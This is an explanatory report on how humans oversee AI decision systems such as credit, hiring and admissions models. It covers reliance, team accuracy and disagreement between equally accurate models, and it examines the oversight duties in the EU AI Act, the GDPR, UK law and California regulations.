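# What human overseers of AI outputs need, and whether showing them disagreement between models helps

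## What overseeing an AI output involves

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and can correct it, reject it or stop the system. Laws and company policies require it mostly where a system helps decide something important about a person, such as a loan, a job or a diagnosis. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law require it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe.

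A loan application is a typical case. A bank's model takes in an applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing and returns a score, which is a single number or label for the case. Suppose the score is a 60% risk of default, so the bank's software recommends a refusal. A loan officer reads the file and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the officer has the final say and can allow for circumstances such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship. The officer is the overseer, the score and the recommendation are the output, and the decision is the approval or refusal she signs.

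Other people at the bank may monitor the model too. Developers can track its error rate over months, and compliance officers can check it against the law; Gaube and colleagues count both as oversight. But the loan officer is the one who can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant. To do that, she needs to recognise when the model has gone wrong, often with little more to go on than the file and the number, though she does not need to predict defaults better than the model does.

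### Two models, two scores

The number depends on the applicant and also on choices that have nothing to do with him, such as which years of data the developers used and which type of model they picked. An equally accurate model overall, built on other choices, might have put his risk at 40%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions for the same person.

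In the smallest example, two yes-or-no features sort 100 cases into four groups of 25. A simple linear rule can classify at most three of the groups correctly, and there are four ways to do that, each failing on a different group. Each of these four rules is therefore right in 75 cases, but any two of them disagree on 50. Accuracy gives a bank no reason to prefer one rule to another, although the choice determines what happens to many applicants.

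Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found something similar with real applicants. They built two models for the admissions office of a selective US university, using the same features and method, but trained one on a single earlier admissions cycle and the other on two. The models ranked applications outside their training data about equally well, scoring 86.9 and 87.8 on a standard measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet they gave 73.2% of the 19,545 new applicants different scores on the one-to-ten decile scale that admissions officers saw. Somewhat under half of those differences were a single decile, which may mean very little, but the paper's counts imply that about a fifth of all applicants got scores three or more deciles apart. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale, among the applicants who are hardest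 to decide on. Some of it probably reflects real differences between the two cycles, and not just chance variation in the training data.

An officer who sees an 8 has no way of knowing whether the other model gave an 8 as well, or a 4.

Such a gap does not prove an error. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes correctness from multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have given a different prediction. Two models can agree and both be wrong. The existence of many good models also does not mean that most people's scores are arbitrary, because that depends on how far the models' predictions overlap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies models that predict reoffending, concludes that the problem may be much milder than worst-case calculations suggest.

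### Following and overriding

The officer has to follow the recommendation or override it. She over-relies on the advice if she follows it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it if she rejects it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a machine's output automatically, can cause over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency. *Check the box!* (2023) describes it in hiring, where a recruiter with an AI dashboard may accept its preselection of applicants without much thought. A recruiter who thinks hard and still accepts bad advice has also over-relied, but not because of automation bias, and a reminder to be careful would probably not have helped.

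A person can avoid under-relying on an AI by accepting all its advice, or avoid over-relying on it by rejecting everything, so neither rate alone is a good measure of judgment. A more useful measure is discernment, which is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice. Discernment can be low even among professionals. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported on an experiment in which human-resources and banking staff from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one without that programming. This roughly illustrates a lack of discernment, although unfair advice is not quite the same as wrong advice.

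Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort every case of this kind into four outcomes. The table gives illustrative numbers for each outcome, based on 100 AI loan recommendations, 75 of them correct.

| | AI advice is right (75 cases) | AI advice is wrong (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer follows it | 60 right decisions | 15 wrong decisions (over-reliance) |
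| Overseer overrides it | 15 wrong decisions (under-reliance) | 10 right decisions |

The scheme assumes a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. With more than two options, an overseer can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

Researchers do not all count the same cases when they measure over-reliance, so the same behaviour can produce quite different published rates. In the table, an officer who would have refused the loan anyway still counts as following the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers in those cases that people then switched to.

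### Team accuracy

The share of right final decisions follows directly from the table. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *F* the share of right advice that the overseer follows, and *O* the share of wrong advice that she overrides. Then:

**team accuracy = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *O***

In the example, *a* is 0.75, *F* is 60/75 or 0.8, and *O* is 10/25 or 0.4. The team's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, or 70 right decisions out of 100, five fewer than the AI would get alone.

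The officer in this example has some ability to tell right advice from wrong. She follows 80% of the AI's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, a difference of 20 percentage points. She overrides the AI in 25 cases, the same number it gets wrong, but only 10 of those overrides are in cases where the AI is wrong. The other 15 turn right answers into wrong ones.

For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, more than half of the overrides have to be correct. This is difficult because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. When the AI is right in 75% of cases, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones three to one, so the officer must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. She is only twice as likely (40% against 20%). As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and the required ratio rises, to more than nine at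 90% accuracy and more than nineteen at 95%.

People may also try less hard when the model is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports earlier evidence from recruiting that experienced recruiters gained from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. If that holds more widely, *O* may fall as *a* rises, and anyone predicting a team's accuracy with a better model can't assume that the overseer will perform as before.

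### Why more overriding is not better oversight

Suppose the bank tells the officer to be more critical, and she becomes 10 percentage points more likely to override any recommendation, right or wrong. *F* falls to 0.7 and *O* rises to 0.5. She now catches 12.5 of the AI's errors per hundred cases, up from 10, which would look like an improvement to a manager who counted only caught errors. But she also changes 22.5 right answers to wrong ones, up from 15, and team accuracy drops to 65%. The analysis by Schoeffer and colleagues implies that, with an AI of this accuracy, an overseer who overrides more than half of all cases cannot be more accurate than the AI, however well she chooses which to override.

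An overseer with no discernment can also score well, which makes accuracy a misleading measure of oversight. Such an overseer follows a share *A* of the advice whether or not it is right, so *F* = *A* and *O* = 1 − *A*. The formula then gives a team accuracy of (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*, which rises with *A* whenever the AI is right more than half the time. At 75% AI accuracy, someone who follows 90% of recommendations at random gets 70 out of 100 cases right, the same as the officer who had some discernment. Someone who follows every recommendation gets 75. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as mere compliance with the system, even when the resulting accuracy is high.

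Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two interface changes that each raise the human-AI team's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first change, people follow the AI's advice in 30% of cases, down from 50%, and all the advice they follow is right. With the second, they follow it in 90% of cases, and every override is a mistake. The two changes would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

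Something close to this happened when Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice (20.8% of all trials against 9.7%). The researchers compared four displays. The plainest gave only the AI's overall verdict, and the richest added written explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. People followed right advice more (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but caught wrong advice less (35.4%, down from 43.8%), although the differences in catching errors across the four displays were small enough to be chance. Discernment, calculated from those rates, rose from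 about 12 percentage points to about 13. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from people agreeing with the AI more often, and with every display they did worse than the AI alone. The participants were ordinary car buyers who got no feedback on their answers, so a trained officer might well do better.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others, so this result doesn't prove that a bank should remove its loan officers. If the errors that the officer in the example catches are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the errors she adds, she is worth having even at 70%. The formula also requires a known right answer. A granted loan has one, since the borrower either repays or doesn't, but Lee and colleagues point out that admissions decisions have none, because a university weighs several aims that have no common measure.

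### An ideal reader and a real one

An overseer can raise *F* and *O* together only if she has some idea which cases the model gets wrong. A second model's verdict might help her do that. In the 100-case example from Marx and colleagues, any two of the four rules agree on 50 cases, where both are right, and disagree on the other 50, where each is right half the time. An overseer who knew this would review only the cases where the rules disagree. With a single score, she could not tell the two groups apart. The example is idealized, though, and real models often make the same mistakes as each other.

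The admissions study suggests we shouldn't assume that people would use the information that way. Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score the officers saw for each applicant. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but even a one-point effect would be meaningful when only 5.44% of applicants get in. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but discounted modest differences, and the experiment doesn't show which. They also never saw the two scores side by side, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to a visible disagreement.

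*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares real decision-makers with a rational one who has the same information. It separates two kinds of loss, one from relying on the AI too much or too little and one that remains because people misjudge which cases deserve reliance. For any signal shown to an overseer, including disagreement between models, researchers can work out from the models' records alone how much could be learned from it by an ideal reader, who knows how often each pattern of verdicts goes with an error. But to find out what people do when they see the signal, researchers have to watch them decide.

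## What the law requires of overseers and of those who appoint them

The loan officer's job exists partly because European law requires someone to do it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components in regulated products, and others are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants, assessing students or deciding who is creditworthy. Every high-risk system must allow for human oversight.

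The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The main oversight rules place no duties on the officer. Article 14 sets out what the provider must enable her to do, and Article 26 sets out what sort of person the deployer must appoint. If she signs every recommendation unread, she hasn't broken either article, but the bank may have broken the law by failing to train or support her.

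### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article does not define "effectively" in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes. Paragraph 2 comes closest by stating that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. So the officer's role is to deal with these remaining risks, not to compensate for inadequate testing.

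Human oversight is also meant to do more than catch inaccurate outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use an example from hiring. A provider promises that its tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The tool has missed the provider's target, but the overseer still has to decide whether the result is unfair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her, and she has to consider EU discrimination law, where judges have relied more on context than on statistics. The groups are also so small that selecting one more woman would have closed the gap.

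Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 with two running examples, an automatic system for granting public aid and a smart insulin pump. The guide says that a person often can't, or shouldn't, intervene in every decision a system makes. It recommends stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight. For example, nobody could approve each dose from an insulin pump, so much of the protection would have to be built into the device.

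Paragraph 4 lists the five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The loan officer would need to know the model's average accuracy and also where it does badly, perhaps with self-employed applicants or people new to the country. To monitor the model, she would need to see each week's refusals together as well as the individual files. If a faulty data feed made the model refuse twice as many people one week, each refusal could still look reasonable by itself.

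The next ability, in 14(4)(b), is to "remain aware" of automation bias. The word "remain" suggests that a single warning during induction training is not enough. The text does not define how much reliance is too much. Awareness is also not enough to identify errors, since an officer may know that she tends to agree with the model and still not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, under 14(4)(c), taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. If the screen shows a 60% risk of default, she would need to know what counts as a default, over what period, and whether about 60 in 100 applicants with that score defaulted. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's technical requirements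 into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. One question on 14(4)(c) is about the tools that help a recruiter interpret a candidate's score. Possible answers include feature importance (which facts about the candidate moved the score most) and counterfactuals (what change to the CV would have changed the score). They argue that without such tools, a recruiter can't detect errors or biased reasoning behind the score.

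Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. On the screen this might be a single button, but in practice the officer also needs time to read the file and a manager who won't hold each override against her. To reverse a refusal after the bank has sent the letter, she also needs a way to reopen the applicant's case.

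Finally, 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For a credit model, the safe state is probably one where staff process applications by hand. Stopping an insulin pump could hurt the patient, so whoever stops it has to know what happens next. The loan officer may not be the right person to have the stop button, because halting the model affects every applicant at the bank and she sees only her own cases. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, which seems to let the bank divide the five abilities among several people.

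Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, such as from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could exempt much of its use, depending on how many countries adopt it.

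### What the provider tells the deployer, and whom the deployer appoints

An overseer first learns about the model from the provider's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain. Among other things, they must give the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could lower it, and the human oversight measures, including technical features that help people interpret outputs. The provider must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and explain how to interpret the output only "where applicable".

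The accuracy stated in these instructions describes the model as a whole, so the instructions for the four rules in the example from Marx and colleagues could give identical figures without showing that the rules conflict.

A provider may also lack information. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment tools that a provider builds on another company's general-purpose model. The Act entitles that provider to fairly high-level documentation about the model, but only regulators receive the fuller version, which details training and design choices. The provider is still legally responsible for the finished tool. If the developer updates the model, candidates' scores may change for reasons the provider can't fully explain, and the recruiter using the tool will know even less.

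Article 13 addresses the deployer, so a bank could receive good instructions and never use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* concerns the officer, and requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer who knows credit well but can't overturn a refusal would fail this test, and so would one who has full power but no training on the model. Article 26 doesn't set minimum hours of training or a maximum caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading it together with Article 14, so that what counts as necessary depends on what someone requires to have the five abilities.

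Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, although they may organise their own staff and resources as they like to carry out the oversight measures. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law is deemed to have met the monitoring duty, but it must still appoint competent overseers. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may help anyone who later wants to find out how the overseer behaved.

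### Dates, the draft standard and the guidelines

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. On the European Commission's current timeline, the rules for Annex III systems, including those used in credit and hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products covered by Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

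The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a transitional rule under which systems already on the market come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Technical standards will probably define much of what "effective" oversight means in practice. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. In mid-November DIN's project page still listed it as a draft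 and gave no result from the comment period. It covers terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that buys its model from someone else is therefore not the main audience, although it employs the overseer.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The reasoning is that adding a human reviewer, such as a loan officer who checks a credit model's output, doesn't change the purpose for which the provider intends the system.

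Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improve work a person has already finished, or detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment. The kind of human involvement can help a provider show that its system qualifies. The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Software that extracts information from CVs may qualify, but a tool that ranks the candidates does not, and a system that profiles individuals is high-risk even if it would otherwise qualify.

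The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also leave open what good oversight consists of, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. That bias, automation bias, is the only one the Act names. They found little explanation for the choice in the legislative history. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on automation bias in an opinion, but the final recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, no longer discuss it.

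Their main complaint is that the Act places the duty on the provider, which is the wrong party, or at least not the only right one. The psychological research they review attributes automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, accountability and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but most of the other causes arise in the deployer's workplace. A loan officer there with sixty files to clear before five o'clock will rely on the score however well the provider has worded its warning.

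They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and nobody can tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it, since people follow wrong advice for other reasons too. Showing a bias normally takes many decisions, and often an experiment. Re-creating a bank's working conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received or the time stamps on their decisions. It would be easy to criticise an officer who approved forty refusals at ten-second intervals, but much harder to assess one who took five minutes over each and still agreed every time, particularly where nobody can establish the right answers.

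If the law mentions only over-reliance, providers may have an incentive to protect themselves by making overseers more suspicious, for instance by having the system display warnings that its output may be wrong. The deployer and the people it decides about are then harmed by the extra mistaken overrides, which in the loan example outweighed the extra errors that the officer caught. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act has no matching provision for algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it is more accurate. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human errors to a shift of power towards machines. That position would be coherent, but it isn't stated in the Act.

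They propose a stricter reading of the word "effectively". If oversight has to be effective, a provider can't meet its duty with a notice that nobody has shown to work, and deployers must provide the training and support that Article 26 requires. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias in practice, though they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require this for every system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

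The Act offers an answer to some of this criticism. A provider can prescribe oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions, so a provider could include a maximum caseload in them. The deployer's freedom to organise its staff lets it decide how to implement such a limit, but probably not whether to implement it. On paper, this narrows the gap between the party with the duty and the party with the control. However, a provider that wants to sell software to busy banks has a commercial reason to leave the limit out.

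The fear that providers will settle for a notice may also be too pessimistic. AESIA's guide lists an awareness measure called "forced error", which sounds much more active than a warning label. The modest wording of Article 14(4)(b) is easier to defend than a legal duty to reduce automation bias, which would require a reliable way to measure that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves describe the science of its causes and remedies as unsettled.

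### How much human involvement is enough

The AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Organisations therefore have a motive to argue that a human was involved, and courts have to decide when that is true.

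The leading case is the December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared information and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the ruling depends on how decisive the score was in the whole process of granting the loan, even if the person at the bank had real power to decide otherwise.

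They argue that a bank and its provider can therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still produce a decision that the GDPR treats as automated. Even if the officer has all five abilities, good training and full authority, Article 22 can apply if the score determines the outcome of nearly every case in practice. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in 2021, before the judgment, when they wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible if "qualified" means that the overseer influences outcomes in practice, but neither law spells this out.

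The SCHUFA test can also conflict with accuracy. The loan officer would get more cases right by following every recommendation, but she would then be drawing on the score as strongly as possible. A bank might respond by expecting some overrides in its records, and an officer who overrode recommendations at random to provide them would make the bank's decisions worse.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosens the rules on automated decisions. Organisations may make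 most such decisions as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

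California's conditions resemble parts of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, since both regimes require people who can interpret the output and have the power to depart from it. But in California an involved reviewer takes the technology outside the rules on automated decisions, while under the AI Act, if the draft guidelines stand, a credit model is high-risk whether or not someone reviews its output. A California business therefore has more to gain than one under the AI Act from describing a hurried reviewer as an involved one. Regulators could challenge that description using California's requirement that the reviewer analyse the output, but they would have to show what the reviewer did with her time, a problem of proof similar to the one Laux and Ruschemeier describe for automation bias.

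The legal test under these laws is whether the person could have intervened, or whether the score in effect decided the case. None of them requires overseers to catch a set share of errors. An officer who cannot tell a correct output from a wrong one could satisfy California's conditions by reading each file carefully, even if the resulting decisions were wrong.

### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

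Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that the policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't. If he is right, the policies may do harm. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can avoid defending it by pointing to the human who has the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

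In the loan example, suppose the bank's model treats recent immigrants badly. If no officer reviewed the cases, the bank would have to explain why it refuses people based on such a model. Adding an officer makes the model easier to adopt without improving it, because the bank can reply that an experienced professional reviews every case, even if she has four minutes per file and no way of knowing how the model treats immigrants.

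Green instead proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The AI Act partly addresses this. A provider can't substitute oversight for the requirements on risk management, data and accuracy, and oversight deals with the risks that remain. Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't declare a system low-risk just because it has added a reviewer. But Laux and Ruschemeier think the Article 6(3) exceptions leave a gap. One exception depends on whether a system is meant to influence a human assessment without proper review, yet a system meant only to support people can still sway them through automation bias.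 The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, and no authority checks that decision before the system reaches the market.

Article 27 resembles part of Green's proposal. It requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, so the bank would have to do an assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures, among other things. The obligation applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Deployers will have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 requires less than Green's scheme, because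 a bank can describe its oversight measures without showing that they catch errors, and nobody votes on the outcome.

Another reply accepts Green's evidence but keeps the overseers. Johann Laux argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that institutions should expect overseers to fail and organise themselves accordingly, as democracies do with officials. Laux and Green perhaps disagree less than it seems, since both want the institution to answer for the quality of oversight. Green's evidence is a strong reason not to accept a risky system merely because a human will watch it, but a weaker reason to remove the human from a system that the bank will use anyway, particularly if the few errors she catches would have caused serious harm. How strong the objection is in a given case depends on whether the overseer catches errors, which is an empirical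 question.

### Whether anyone must show a disagreement between models

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not mention disagreement between models, and neither do the provisions on human involvement in the GDPR, the UK Act or California's regulations. The EU AI Act requires a second opinion for biometric identification, but it must come from a second person. If an officer sees an applicant's risk put at 60%, and the provider knows that an equally accurate version of its model would have put it at 40%, the provider has no express duty to tell the officer.

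The five abilities could still support an argument for showing overseers a second model's verdict. Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant limitations, and it is a limitation if a score depends on which years of data the developers happened to use. A second verdict might also count as one of the interpretation tools in Article 14(4)(c).

Article 14(4)(b) gives a third reason to show overseers disagreement, since a visible conflict between models would remind them that the output could have been different. Laux and Ruschemeier predict that providers may comply by notifying overseers of doubts about an output's reliability, and disagreement between two models is one possible source of such doubts. But they raise the idea partly as a warning, because frequent notices of doubt may lead people to override good advice along with bad.

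The argument is weak as a reading of present law. The five abilities are required only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and 14(4)(c) refers to the tools "available", which hardly obliges a provider to build and maintain another model. General information about the model's limits would probably satisfy 14(4)(a), even if overseers received no signal about individual cases. The argument works better as a reason why a provider might choose to show disagreement, which the provider could count towards compliance if it helped overseers.

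A provider who made that choice would have more to explain in its instructions. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems count as a single system for classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Two credit models side by side on the officer's screen would therefore probably be one high-risk system, with one set of instructions. Those instructions would have to help the bank interpret the combined output, including what it means when one model gives 60% and the other 40%, and how often both are wrong when they agree.

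## What an overseer needs in order to catch errors

The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it does not specify what makes oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions, all needed to prevent harm reliably: epistemic access (she knows that a harm is coming and how to stop it), causal power (she has the power to stop it), self-control (she can carry out what she decides) and fitting intentions (she wants to stop it).

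### The four conditions

Suppose a fault in a bank's data feed deletes an applicant's second salary, and the model then refuses him a loan. The loan officer who reviews the refusal is alert and conscientious, and she could reverse it with one click. But her file comes from the same feed, so nothing she can see looks wrong, and she approves the refusal. She lacks only epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the situation she is deciding in.

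Now suppose the applicant attached his payslips and she notices the missing salary. She enters an override, but the software sent the refusal letter an hour earlier and nobody at the bank acts on late overrides. She knows about the error but lacks the causal power to correct it. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a "pseudo-option". Another example is a stop button that doesn't work.

To show how self-control can fail, they describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. She knows the risks, has a working brake and wants to prevent accidents, but the job is so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused on it. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect. A split-second reaction still counts as self-controlled, so someone who hits the stop button by reflex as a factory robot swings towards a worker is an effective overseer.

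Their example of unfitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and reverses its high rankings of people of colour. Ordinary job descriptions can cause milder versions of the problem. An HR manager may have to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's selection. If she can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict, and she may neglect the one her boss doesn't ask about.

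On this account, knowledge, power and self-control are also what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A bank therefore can't fairly blame an officer for an error she had no means of seeing, which supports Ben Green's complaint that employees take the blame for bad systems. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people sense this themselves. In its experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. So taking away an overseer's power might also weaken her sense that she understands the situation, though feeling less knowledgeable doesn't necessarily mean catching fewer errors.

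A weakness of the definition is that "sufficient" knowledge means enough to achieve the purpose of oversight, so an overseer who has it will succeed almost by definition. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because an insulin pump and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. The conditions are useful for diagnosing why oversight failed, but a bank that wants to know whether its officer knows enough will need a measurement.

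### Layers of oversight and what each is for

One person rarely meets all four conditions, so the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm, as the loan officer does. In systemic oversight, someone reviews many cases together and changes the model or how people use it. For example, a developer might notice that accuracy has drifted and retrain the model. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, such as a compliance officer who orders that retraining in response to complaints.

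Overseers at different layers have to communicate. The officer who finds the missing salary can fix one application, but only someone with access to the data feed can fix the cause, so she needs a way to report it. Adding overseers does not necessarily make a system safer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

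They also distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when bank staff process applications by hand during an outage. Error detection means recognising inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy, the only aim that accounts for errors the overseer adds, means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged.

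For monitoring to succeed, the relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice and interpret them correctly. Cues might include a broken rule, an unusual run of outputs, a valid estimate of the model's confidence or a second model's verdict. Displaying a second model's verdict makes it available, but the overseer still has to work out what it implies about the case.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

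Gaube and colleagues apply signal detection theory to monitoring. The theory describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present among noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a blip is an aircraft. For the loan officer, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Each file leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average than right ones, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some errors look ordinary and some sound recommendations look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold.

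Whether an overseer objects to a recommendation depends on her sensitivity and her threshold. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates wrong recommendations from right ones, and her threshold is how suspicious she must be before she objects. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also overrides more right recommendations. To catch more errors without overriding more right recommendations, she needs greater sensitivity.

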